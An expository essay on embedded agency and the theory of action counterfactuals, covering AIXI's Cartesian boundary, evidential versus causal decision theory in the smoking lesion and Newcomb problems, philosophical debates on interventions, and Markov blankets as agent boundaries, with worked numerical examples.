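# Whether a theory of counterfactuals can treat the agent as part of its world

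## What it means for an agent to be part of the world it models

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among possible actions. In most versions, the agent works out what would happen under each action and takes the one with the best result. Claims about what would happen if the agent took a given action are called action counterfactuals. The agent will take only one of the actions, so most of these claims are about things that never happen. Statisticians and philosophers have good methods for such claims when the agent is outside the system it acts on, as an experimenter is outside a test tube. But people, animals and robots are physical parts of the world they reason about, and their decisions are events in it like any others. The problem of understanding such agents is called embedded agency. *Embedded Agency*, a reference entry by Pace and Noosphere89 on the Alignment Forum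 (a website for research on AI safety), describes it as not yet a fully formalized research agenda.

Introductions to the subject usually start with two characters from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can model the whole game, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

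Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no function to feed inputs to, and the action she ends up taking is "just another fact about the environment". Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and they give four ways Emmy's position differs from Alexei's.

Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. Alexei's screen and controller form what the literature calls a Cartesian boundary, an assumed line between agent and environment that only observations and actions cross. Physical systems tend to interact with their surroundings in other ways, wherever that line is drawn. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. Running on real hardware, it used the tracks on its own motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby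 computers, which nobody had listed among its inputs.

Emmy is also smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself, so she may work out what she will do before she does it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and these can break, change or work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as four separate topics. For example, a world much larger than the agent has room for a copy of the agent, and if there is a copy, the agent's decision also appears in places that no output channel reaches.

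### The boundary in AIXI

The dualistic picture has an exact mathematical form, and it is worth going through because the formula shows where the boundary sits. AIXI is an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It plans with a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) over all computable environments. It interacts with its environment in cycles: in cycle $k$ it outputs an action $a_k$ and gets back an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, up to a final cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole agent in one line. With $e_i$ short for the observation and reward of cycle $i$, and $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ for the full runs of actions and of what comes back, the line is:

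$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[ \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents a hypothesis about how the environment works. $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum covers the programs whose output matches a given history. It weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The bracket is the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima represent a search through future cycles, which alternates between averaging over what the environment might send back and taking the best action. AIXI learns because programs that contradict what it has already observed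 drop out of the last sum.

Suppose, unrealistically, that only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and that one cycle remains. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, going left yields a reward of 1 and going right yields 0. Under the longer program, going left yields 0 and going right yields 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 0.6 for going right, so AIXI goes left.

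Each program in that example gave an output for left and an output for right, although AIXI goes only one way. Because actions are arguments of $U$, one can find out what would happen under another action by substituting it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) separates the agent from the environment by modeling them as two Turing machines that share an input tape and an output tape but have "mutually inaccessible work tapes". Nothing in the environment can therefore read or damage the agent's reasoning. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats its own policy, the rule that maps histories to actions, as something no event in the environment can overwrite.

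Their notation reflects the same point. They write $\nu(e\,||\,a)$ for the probability that an environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e$ when the agent supplies the actions $a$. They use a double bar instead of the single bar of ordinary conditional probability because $\nu$ takes the actions as given and assigns them no probability.

AIXI also could not appear among its own hypotheses, because the programs $q$ are all computable and AIXI is not. A computer can only approach AIXI's choices in the limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though other agents may do better in particular environments. Demski and Garrabrant find that result fairly trivial because it nearly restates AIXI's definition. They still think AIXI is valuable as a model of Alexei, but they argue that Emmy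 needs more than an approximation to it, because some of her problems never arise for AIXI.

### Conditioning and intervention

When a model of the world has no separate input for the agent's action, the agent has to derive its counterfactuals from the model in some other way. The two standard methods give different answers often enough to have divided decision theorists for half a century.

Conditioning means updating on the news that something is the case. The probability of $B$ given $A$ is

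$$P(B\,|\,A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)},$$

that is, one keeps the possibilities in which $A$ holds, throws out the rest and rescales. Intervention, written $do(X = x)$, means setting a variable by replacing its normal cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it the form in common use today. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, applies that form to a classic case in which a genetic lesion makes people more inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer. With $G$ for the lesion, $A$ for smoking and $Y$ for cancer, the model is a list of assignments:

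$$G := f_G(\varepsilon_G), \qquad A := f_A(G, \varepsilon_A), \qquad Y := f_Y(G, A, \varepsilon_Y)$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. Causes go on the right of the := sign and the effect on the left. To intervene on smoking, one deletes the line for $A$ and writes the chosen value wherever $A$ occurs in the other lines. The line for $G$ doesn't change, so intervening on smoking gives no information about the lesion.

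Conditioning on smoking and intervening on it can give very different probabilities of cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version of the smoking lesion problem in which smoking has no effect on cancer, and 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get cancer. If, in an invented population, half the people have the lesion, and 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it smoke, then 90% of smokers have the lesion. The probability of cancer given smoking is therefore 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%, and the probability given not smoking is 10.8%. An intervention on smoking leaves the share with the lesion at one half, so the probability of cancer is 50% whether people are made to smoke or not to smoke.

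Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the action whose causal effects one expects to be best. With $U$ now standing for utility, the worth of the outcome to the agent, and $E$ for expected value, they differ in one symbol:

$$\text{EDT: } \arg\max_a E(U\,|\,A = a) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } \arg\max_a E(U\,|\,do(A = a))$$

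Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. In the invented population, an EDT agent values smoking at $109,000 and abstaining at $892,000, so it abstains. A CDT agent values them at $501,000 and $500,000, so it smokes. Most people agree with CDT, since abstaining does not improve the agent's health. The best-known reply from defenders of EDT is that an agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by giving in to it.

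### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The majority is much smaller in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. Otherwise, she leaves it empty.

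Under EDT, the agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so it expects $990,000. If it takes both, the opaque box is 1% likely to be full, so it expects $10,000 from that box plus the certain $1,000, or $11,000. It therefore takes one box, and with these sums it would do the same with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

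CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as already fixed, so intervening on the action does not change them. Let $p$ be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × $p$. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of $p$, so the agent takes both. Because the predictor foresees this, the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

A predictor with such a record is an odd thing to meet. The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure with no predictor in it. An agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They reason in the same way and know it, but neither can influence the other. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares give, one table serves for both problems:

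| | Box is full / twin cooperates | Box is empty / twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box / cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes / defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. Under CDT, the agent holds her twin's choice fixed and finds that defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. Under EDT, the agent takes her own cooperation as conclusive evidence that her twin will cooperate, so she cooperates. Her twin does too, and each gets $1,000,000.

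For an embedded agent, some cells of the table may be impossible. If both twins run the same deterministic procedure, the top right and bottom left cells cannot occur, yet the causal argument for defecting uses all four. Soares and Fallenstein object to CDT because it ignores connections that are logical rather than causal, and so compares the agent's options in worlds where one procedure gives two different outputs. Many decision theorists accept the causal argument anyway. The philosopher James Joyce holds that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people, and that an agent is not at fault for meeting a predictor who does so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays according to what the agent does, whatever the reasoning behind it, so the agent could have had the money by predictably taking one box.

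Sjölander points out that both camps tend to declare a winner without defining winning, and he proposes a measure: the average payoff if a policy-maker could set the decision theory of a whole population. On his assumptions, CDT does better than EDT only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is a tenth of a percentage point. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model includes an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. Sjölander gives sensible reasons for including one, but he, rather than the agent inside the problem, makes that choice.

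### What a theory of counterfactuals would have to do

The five requirements that follow combine points scattered through this literature; none of the works lists them in this form.

1. The agent's action is a fact in the same model as everything else. AIXI fails this, since its hypotheses give no probability to its own actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call such agents decoupled. Their own agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each containing agent and environment together, and predict their own actions along with what they will observe. The change has consequences for choice. When Wyeth and Hutter put AIXI's actions and percepts under one distribution, each action became evidence about which hypothesis is true, and the agent's reasoning turned into a form of EDT.

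2. Every available action gets a value, even one the agent can infer it will not take. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, as Soares and Fallenstein stress, and an accurate enough description gives all the others probability zero. Conditioning on one of those means dividing zero by zero. (Which actions count as available is a further question, which they set aside.)

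3. The values are right in plain cases. It is easy to make a theory return some number for every action, and the number may be absurd. An agent that cares only about money should value taking a ten-dollar bill above taking a five-dollar bill, and the five-and-ten problem consists in the fact that some simple formal agents do the reverse. A plain case here is one in which nobody disputes the answer. Newcomb's problem does not qualify, so this requirement takes no side between CDT and EDT.

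4. The theory handles copies and predictors by rule and not by the modeller's choice. Functional decision theory, the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, has the agent suppose a different output for its decision procedure, so that every copy of the procedure changes together. This gives cooperation between twins, but something must first determine what counts as a copy. They write down an operator for supposing a logical statement true and concede that it isn't clear how to define it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the gap as an epistemic problem: nobody can yet say, even in principle, how such an agent would find out which things depend on its decision rule. Imperfect copies make matters worse. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's control over a similar agent should fall off as the similarity does, and then ask how that would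 work.

5. No boundary comes from outside, and the model fits inside the agent. Causal graphs usually represent the agent's action as a single node. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a sufficiently accurate description of a machine contains no such node, only a great many transistors, and that somebody has to draw a line around some of them and label it "the action". The line can also leave out what matters, for instance when the machine might overheat and some choices take more computation than others. The two halves of this requirement belong together because a boundary is what lets a dualistic agent leave itself out of its model. Without one the model has to cover the agent too, and a complete self-model would be as big as the agent. An embedded agent must therefore work with something coarser, which puts realizability in doubt, the condition that the true process has positive probability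 in the agent's prior.

Meulemans and colleagues have their own formal list of requirements, which is a useful check on this one. They want a class of policies, a class of environments and a class of universes, each broad enough to contain everything computable. Combining any policy with any environment must give a universe that the agent already considers possible, and the agent that plans over those universes must itself be among the policies. These conditions make precise the demand that the agent belong to its own model. They don't cover the value of an action the agent is certain not to take, and they don't limit the agent's size. Meulemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the list leaves out parts of embedded agency, such as an agent that rewrites its own policy or has it rewritten by the environment.

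Some of the five requirements are in tension. A model that includes the agent's action as a fact may also contain enough information to determine that action, and a better model is more likely to. Every other action then has probability zero in the model, but the agent needs the values of those actions to compare its options. AIXI avoids this problem because it has no beliefs about its own action.

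## Causal intervention and its need for something outside the model

Intervention seems to avoid this difficulty because it replaces whatever determines the action in the model, so it works even for actions the model gave probability zero. Scientists mostly use it on systems they stand outside of, such as patients in a drug trial. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a public lecture from 1996, Pearl (2009) remarks that interventions disappear once the model includes the whole universe. If so, an agent that models itself as part of the world may be unable to use them.

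### Surgery on equations

The list of assignments for the smoking lesion is an example of a structural causal model. In general, each variable in such a model has one equation, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes (its parents) and a background term $U_i$, whose value comes from outside the model with some probability distribution:

$$V_i := f_i(\text{parents of } V_i,\ U_i)$$

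An intervention $do(X = x)$ puts $X := x$ in place of the equation for $X$. Pearl (2014) calls the result a mutilated model, $M_x$, and uses it to define the effect of the intervention:

$$P(Y = y\,|\,do(X = x)) = P_{M_x}(Y = y)$$

The definition assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which one could change without changing the others. Pearl's lecture uses a circuit with two components to show that this is a real assumption. A multiplier takes an input $X$ and outputs $Y = 2X$, and an adder takes $Y$ and outputs $Z = Y + 1$. Setting $Y$ to 0 replaces the multiplier's equation but keeps the adder's, so $Z$ becomes 1 and $X$ stays the same.

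But one can also write the same constraints as $X = Y/2$ and $Y = Z - 1$, which describe a circuit running in the opposite direction. The equation for $Y$ now contains $Z$. Replacing that equation with $Y = 0$ makes $X$ equal to 0 and leaves $Z$ unconstrained. The two pairs of equations have the same solutions, so the solutions alone don't determine what setting $Y$ to 0 would do. An engineer gets the missing information from the wiring diagram.

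### An action and a forecast with a common cause

Suppose that a chess player opens every game with either her king's pawn or her queen's pawn. Her disposition $D$ determines her opening move $A$. Her opponent has studied her, and $D$ also determines his forecast $F$, the opening he prepares for. Let 0 stand for the king's pawn and 1 for the queen's pawn, and let the probability that her disposition is 1 be 0.7. The model has three equations:

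$$D := U_D, \qquad A := D, \qquad F := D$$

This is the structure of Newcomb's problem without the boxes. A spectator who knows the equations and sees her play the king's pawn can infer that $D$ is 0, and therefore that her opponent prepared for the king's pawn. To compute the effect of $do(A = 0)$, one instead deletes $A := D$ and writes $A := 0$. The equations for $D$ and $F$ don't change, so the forecast is still 1 with probability 0.7:

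$$P(F = 0\,|\,A = 0) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(F = 0\,|\,do(A = 0)) = 0.3$$

The difference is easier to see with the possible states written out:

| State (D, A, F) | Original equations | After observing A = 0 | After do(A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

After the intervention, most of the probability is on the state in the bottom row. In that state, the player is disposed to play the queen's pawn and her opponent has prepared for it, but she plays the king's pawn. The original equations rule this state out, because under them $A$ always equals $D$.

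Suppose she wants to surprise her opponent. If she reasons by intervention, she gives the king's pawn a 70% chance of surprising him and the queen's pawn a 30% chance. But as long as the three equations hold, she never surprises him with either. If she also learns that her disposition is 1, she becomes certain that moving the king's pawn would surprise him, but she won't move it.

The gap doesn't depend on determinism, which just makes the example simpler. If her hand slips and she plays the other pawn in one game out of a hundred, the bottom row becomes possible, with probability 0.007. A spectator who sees her play the king's pawn should then think it 2.3% likely that her opponent prepared for the queen's pawn, while the intervention still gives 70%.

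The same thing happens in physics. In *Causal Content and Global Laws*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael imagines a law under which one quantity is always a fixed multiple of another, and a third, later quantity depends on them. Either of the first two might cause the third, or all three might be effects of something earlier. Telling these hypotheses apart requires asking what would happen if one of the first two changed while the other stayed the same, which the law rules out. Ismael calls such suppositions counterlegals. She concludes that a causal model generally contains more information than the laws governing the whole system.

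### Pearl's remark about the whole universe

Pearl makes his remark in reply to Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1913 that advanced science has no use for the word "cause". The equations of physics work in both directions. Newton's law relates force, mass and acceleration, but nothing in the algebra makes the force the cause. Pearl replies that comparing "A causes B" with "B causes A" means comparing two models, one with the equation for A removed and one with the equation for B removed. He then imagines Russell objecting that there is only one model, which consists of all the equations of physics.

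Pearl accepts this. In a model of the entire universe, he says, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since the manipulator and the manipulated are no longer distinct. But scientists rarely model the entire universe. They study one piece of it and treat the rest as background, and interventions come from that background.

Pearl was discussing physics. His remark becomes an argument about embedded agents if one adds a premise about choice and a premise about what such an agent's model contains:

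1. To ask what would happen if the agent took an action is to ask about an intervention on that action.
2. An intervention needs a cause outside the model.
3. An embedded agent's full model of the world has nothing outside it.

If all three premises are true, an embedded agent's full model gives no values for its possible actions. Each premise has opponents, and none is correct exactly as stated.

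### Whether choosing an action is intervening on it

The philosopher James Woodward has worked out in detail what a process must be like to count as an intervention. His conditions, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, concern a process $I$ that changes $X$ and so tests whether $X$ affects $Y$:

- $I$ is the only cause of $X$.
- $I$ does not affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$.
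- No cause of $I$ affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from any on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

These conditions don't mention people or free will, so a natural event can satisfy them. A free choice can fail to satisfy them, as in Woodward's example of a barometer. Low pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings storms. If an experimenter checks the pressure and then sets the dial by hand to match it, the dial still predicts storms without causing them, however free her choice is.

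The chess player is in a similar position. Let $X$ be her move, $Y$ the forecast and $I$ her deliberation before the game. If her disposition shapes her deliberation, then a cause of $I$ affects the forecast without going through her move. If her deliberation is part of the disposition her opponent has studied, then $I$ itself affects the forecast without going through her move. In both cases, her deliberation fails one of Woodward's conditions. If a tournament official picked her opening by tossing a coin instead, the toss would meet them all.

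A defender of intervention can draw a good reply from the discussion of taxes in Pearl's lecture. Governments have raised and lowered taxes in response to economic conditions, so the historical data mix the effects of taxes with the effects of those conditions. Pearl argues that an official evaluating a new tax should compare policies under the same conditions, which means cutting the link that used to connect conditions to policy. The official is part of the economy, but his decision doesn't have to follow the old pattern.

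If $D$ is only the habit visible in the player's past games, and today she is thinking afresh, the same reasoning applies to her. The equation $A := D$ no longer holds, the forecast still reflects her old habit, and her 70% chance of a surprise is correct. If $D$ includes everything that determines her move, including today's thinking, the intervention describes something that cannot happen. An embedded agent's full model is like the second case because it covers the agent's present reasoning as well as its past.

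So it is reasonable to treat a choice as an intervention when the agent's deliberation departs from whatever the forecast relied on. CDT treats every choice as an intervention. Pearl (2015), in *Causation without Manipulation*, quotes Tyler VanderWeele's suggestion that human actions seem free enough for us to imagine one of them being different while everything else stays the same. This may be why people find CDT's treatment natural, but it doesn't show that the treatment gives the right answer for an agent whose reasoning others can predict.

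### Whether an intervention needs a manipulator

Pearl himself denies, in *Causation without Manipulation*, that one has to find a manipulator. He insists that setting a variable is a mathematical operation that has "nothing to do with interventions in the real world". He compares it to a partial derivative, which is well defined for a set of equations whether or not they describe an engine. Once a model is fully specified, setting any variable in it has a definite result, even if nobody could manipulate that variable.

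Woodward calls this a setting intervention and contrasts it with interventions that must be possible in some sense, though not necessarily physically possible. There may be no physical way to change the moon's pull on the tides without also affecting the tides by another route, for instance because any massive body that moved the moon would pull on the oceans too. Woodward still counts the moon's gravity as a cause of the tides, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed.

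Causal claims about the whole universe are a harder case, such as the claim that its state at one time causes its state a moment later. On Woodward's account, it is unclear what an intervention on the earlier state would involve, since there is nothing besides that state to carry it out. He observes that Pearl's remark in the lecture seems to rely on a more demanding notion of intervention than just setting a variable. Reutlinger (2012), in *Getting Rid of Interventions*, argues that causal claims don't need interventions that are only logically possible. According to Woodward, Reutlinger objects to Pearl that one can simply imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws to calculate what comes next.

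Woodward names Christopher Hitchcock's *What Russell got right* (2007) among the sympathetic discussions of Pearl's remark. His *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* also credit Hitchcock with an objection to the idea that setting a variable is enough. One can write the equation for the tides with the moon's pull as the input and the tides as the output, or the other way round. In the second version, setting the tides to a different value yields a different pull, though nobody thinks the tides cause the moon's gravity. The calculation for the whole universe also runs in both directions, so given a different state now, the laws yield a different state a moment ago.

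Hitchcock's objection is especially serious for an agent like the chess player. The player's model allows two states, one with all three variables at 0 and one with all three at 1. The equations $D := A$ and $F := A$, with $A$ equal to 1 in 70% of cases, reproduce the probabilities of those states. Under these equations, $do(A = 0)$ sets the forecast to 0, so playing the king's pawn never surprises her opponent. He makes his forecast before she moves, which is a good reason to reject this version, but that reason has to come from outside the probabilities.

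Pearl's two statements are compatible if one is about using a model and the other is about constructing it, a distinction that *Causation without Manipulation* makes. An intervention is well defined for any finished model because somebody has already decided which equation belongs to which variable. The lecture is about where that assignment comes from, and a bare statement of the laws of the universe doesn't supply it.

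The demand for a cause outside the model is also too strong because an action is only a small part of the universe, so something else in the universe can change it. In a randomized trial, a coin toss decides which patients get the drug. The coin and the patients are both inside the world, and the trial works because, as Pearl notes, researchers assume that nothing measurable about the patients affects the coin. Woodward's conditions require $I$ to be independent of the other causes of the outcome, but not to lie outside the universe, and a model of everything could include a coin like that. The chess player's own decision would still not qualify, because its causes also shaped the forecast.

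Another proposal uses small miracles instead of manipulators. In David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, one imagines a world that matches the actual one as far as possible until a small, local violation of the laws makes the supposition true. *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, a supplement to Woodward's article, describes how Reutlinger and Luke Glynn use this idea to interpret causal claims. For the chess player, the miracle would happen in her brain just before she moved. The forecast would already have been made, so the chance of surprise would again be 70%.

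Under this proposal, the supposition explicitly breaks the laws. She would compare her options by imagining worlds in which her own brain malfunctions, and it isn't obvious why such worlds should guide someone whose brain works normally. Woodward also objects that one needs causal information to know where to put the miracle. A miracle in her childhood that changed her disposition would also lead her to play the king's pawn, and in that world her opponent would have prepared for it. Lewis's account uses the later miracle because it preserves more of the past, but someone who doubts that the forecast should stay fixed has a reason to doubt this rule as well.

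### Whether the agent can stand outside its own model

A model of everything has nothing outside it, and Ismael responds that nobody should try to get causal knowledge from such a model. She compares the universe to a washing machine. One equation could predict the machine's final state from its initial state, but a mechanic needs to know how each part would behave with inputs it never receives in normal operation. The rest of the machine restricts the inputs an installed part receives, so an equation for the whole machine leaves out what the part would do with other inputs. Ismael calls this a "real and absolute loss of modal information", that is, information about what could or would happen.

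She considers the objection that a good theory allows its components to be in any arrangement. There would then be a possible universe for every local intervention, and laws covering all those universes would contain the missing information. She answers that we know which arrangements are possible only because we have studied the components, usually by isolating them in a laboratory. On her view, the rules for components are basic, and the law for the whole universe derives from them.

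This helps embedded agents, which are too small to hold a full model. A chess player can learn what unprepared opponents do from games in which other people surprised them, without modeling the whole world. But a small model is useful only if it leaves out the right things. If hers leaves out the fact that her reasoning shaped the forecast, she will still misjudge her chances, even though the model is smaller and has something outside it.

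Ismael adds that our actions "have for us the status of interventions", because we face the world as agents and not only as observers. Huw Price has developed a related view since the early 1990s. As Woodward describes it, Peter Menzies and Price proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They assess effectiveness using "agent probabilities", which they calculate by supposing that the first event comes about from scratch, as a free act. In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), Price argues that causal concepts depend on their user's situation, so creatures in different circumstances would apply them differently.

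On this view, the position outside the model that an intervention needs is part of the agent's standpoint. While she deliberates, the chess player treats her move as the start of a chain of events and ignores what caused it, though a spectator could trace those causes. This explains how creatures inside a closed universe come to think in causal terms, which Pearl's remark could make seem mysterious.

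Philosophers disagree about how much the standpoint contributes. Woodward finds the view of Menzies and Price implausibly subjective. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, answers that their view is closer to Woodward's than Woodward thinks, but concedes that it lacks some elements Woodward rightly stresses. Ismael (2016), in *How do causes depend on us?*, distinguishes three ways in which concepts can depend on their users and suggests that Price's arguments support only the pragmatic one. Jason DeWitt argues that human concerns help us identify causes, but that the causal relation itself is objective.

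Settling that dispute would not tell the chess player what to do. Her agent probabilities treat her move as having no prior causes, which again gives her a 70% chance of surprising her opponent. If she knows her own disposition, she can also view herself as a spectator would and infer that her opponent is ready for whatever she plays. *The Practical Arrow* (Price 2024) distinguishes agents from mere spectators, including spectators who refer to themselves. An embedded agent that can predict itself is both, and in the chess example the two standpoints give different probabilities that she will surprise her opponent. Menzies and Price's view identifies the agent probabilities as the ones that make a relation causal. It would take a further argument to show that an agent should act on those probabilities when it also has the spectator's.

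### The choice of a cut

The original argument still supports a narrower claim than a ban on action counterfactuals. An agent can use intervention on any piece of the world, provided that someone has separated the piece from its background and divided it into mechanisms. The result can depend heavily on how they do this. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person's eye and hand and an object. If one studies the object and treats the person as background, the movement of the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle. In the same physical system, the light causes the hand to move if one instead studies the brain and treats the object as background.

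The chess example also allows more than one cut. If the player cuts between her disposition and her move, she has a 70% chance of surprising her opponent with the king's pawn. If she cuts just before her disposition and sets $D$ to 0, the move and the forecast change together and she has no chance of surprising him. The intervention is equally exact in both places. In *Causation without Manipulation*, Pearl leaves such decisions to the modeller, who selects the variables that seem relevant to the question. That works for an epidemiologist studying a drug, but an embedded agent has no separate modeller to rely on, so it would need some way to choose the cut from inside the world it is modelling.

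## Boundaries defined by statistical independence

An agent might be able to find its own boundary from the probabilities in its model, without anyone specifying the boundary for it. Events outside a person's body affect her brain through her eyes, skin and other senses. If someone already knew the exact state of these, learning more about the outside shouldn't help him predict what happens in her brain. A set of variables that separates two parts of a model in this way is called a Markov blanket. If agents have Markov blankets, their boundaries are facts about statistical independence, and a computer could search for them.

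Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for use with Bayesian networks, where they simplify calculations. A Bayesian network is a graph with a node for each variable. Arrows run into each node from the variables it directly depends on, and they never form a loop. Let $z$ stand for the variables inside, $b$ for the blanket and $s$ for everything else. The condition is

$$p(s, z\,|\,b) = p(s\,|\,b)\,p(z\,|\,b),$$

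so for someone who knows $b$, learning $s$ makes no difference to the probability of $z$. To find a blanket for a node, one takes its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes it has arrows to) and its children's other parents.

The reason the other parents belong on this list is less obvious. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. The neurons in a patient's spine that make his leg kick may fire because a doctor taps his knee with a hammer, or because his brain sends them a command. The tap and the command are independent until one learns that the neurons fired. After that, learning that there was no tap makes a command almost certain. A blanket around the command therefore has to include the tap as well as the neurons.

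### How much information gets past a sensor

To see how to measure whether a boundary holds, suppose the world is a fair coin $W$. A sensor $S$ copies the coin with probability 0.9, and an inner state $M$ copies the sensor with probability 0.9. The inner state matches the coin 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so it carries information about the world. But if the sensor shows heads, the inner state is heads with probability 0.9 whichever way the coin landed.

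Conditional mutual information puts a number on this. It is the amount by which learning the coin reduces one's uncertainty about the inner state when one already knows the sensor:

$$I(M; W\,|\,S) = H(M\,|\,S) - H(M\,|\,S, W)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a variable takes two values with probabilities $p$ and $1 - p$, its entropy is $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Both terms on the right of the earlier equation equal $h(0.9)$, or 0.469 bits, so their difference is zero.

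Now suppose that 5% of the time the inner state bypasses the sensor and copies the coin directly. The other 95% of the time it works as before. Its chance of matching the sensor now depends on whether the sensor got the coin right:

| | Probability | Inner state matches sensor, no leak | Inner state matches sensor, 5% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor matches coin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| Sensor differs from coin | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.855 |

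Averaged over the two rows, the inner state still matches the sensor 90% of the time, so the first term stays at 0.469. The second term falls slightly:

$$I(M; W\,|\,S) = h(0.9) - \big[\,0.9\,h(0.905) + 0.1\,h(0.855)\,\big] \approx 0.4690 - 0.4674 = 0.0016 \text{ bits}$$

A boundary is exact if this quantity is zero, and approximate if it is no larger than some tolerance. The leaky sensor counts as a boundary with a tolerance of 0.01 bits, but not with a tolerance of 0.001 bits. The probabilities don't determine which tolerance to use. Although the leak occurs one time in twenty, the quantity is only about a third of one percent of its maximum, which is the 0.469 bits it would reach if the inner state always copied the coin.

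The measure can miss a leak entirely. If the sensor never made mistakes, the coin would give no information beyond the sensor's reading, so the result would be zero even though the inner state still copied the coin directly 5% of the time. The result would also be zero if the coin had two heads. A zero therefore means that no information gets past the sensor under these probabilities, but there may still be another route from the coin to the inner state. Finding that route would require changing the coin while holding the sensor's reading fixed, as causal tests for agents do.

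### From a tool of inference to a physical border

Around 2012 the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who originated the free energy principle, began using Markov blankets to describe the boundary between an organism and its environment. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026), the principle is that a system that keeps its structure over time can be described as if it were minimizing an upper bound on how surprising its sensory states are. This description requires a way to tell the system from its surroundings. Friston sorts the variables into external states, internal states and a blanket between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which external states affect internal ones, and active states, through which internal states affect external ones. In the coin example, $W$ is external, $S$ is sensory and $M$ is internal, and there is no active state because the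 internal state doesn't affect the coin.

Friston's best-known demonstration, from 2013, is a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that push and pull on their neighbors. Bruineberg and colleagues describe how he found a blanket in it. He ran the simulation until it seemed to settle, recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, and treated the record as a network. He then labeled the eight most densely connected nodes internal and took their parents, children and children's other parents as the blanket. In the original picture of the soup, the blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane.

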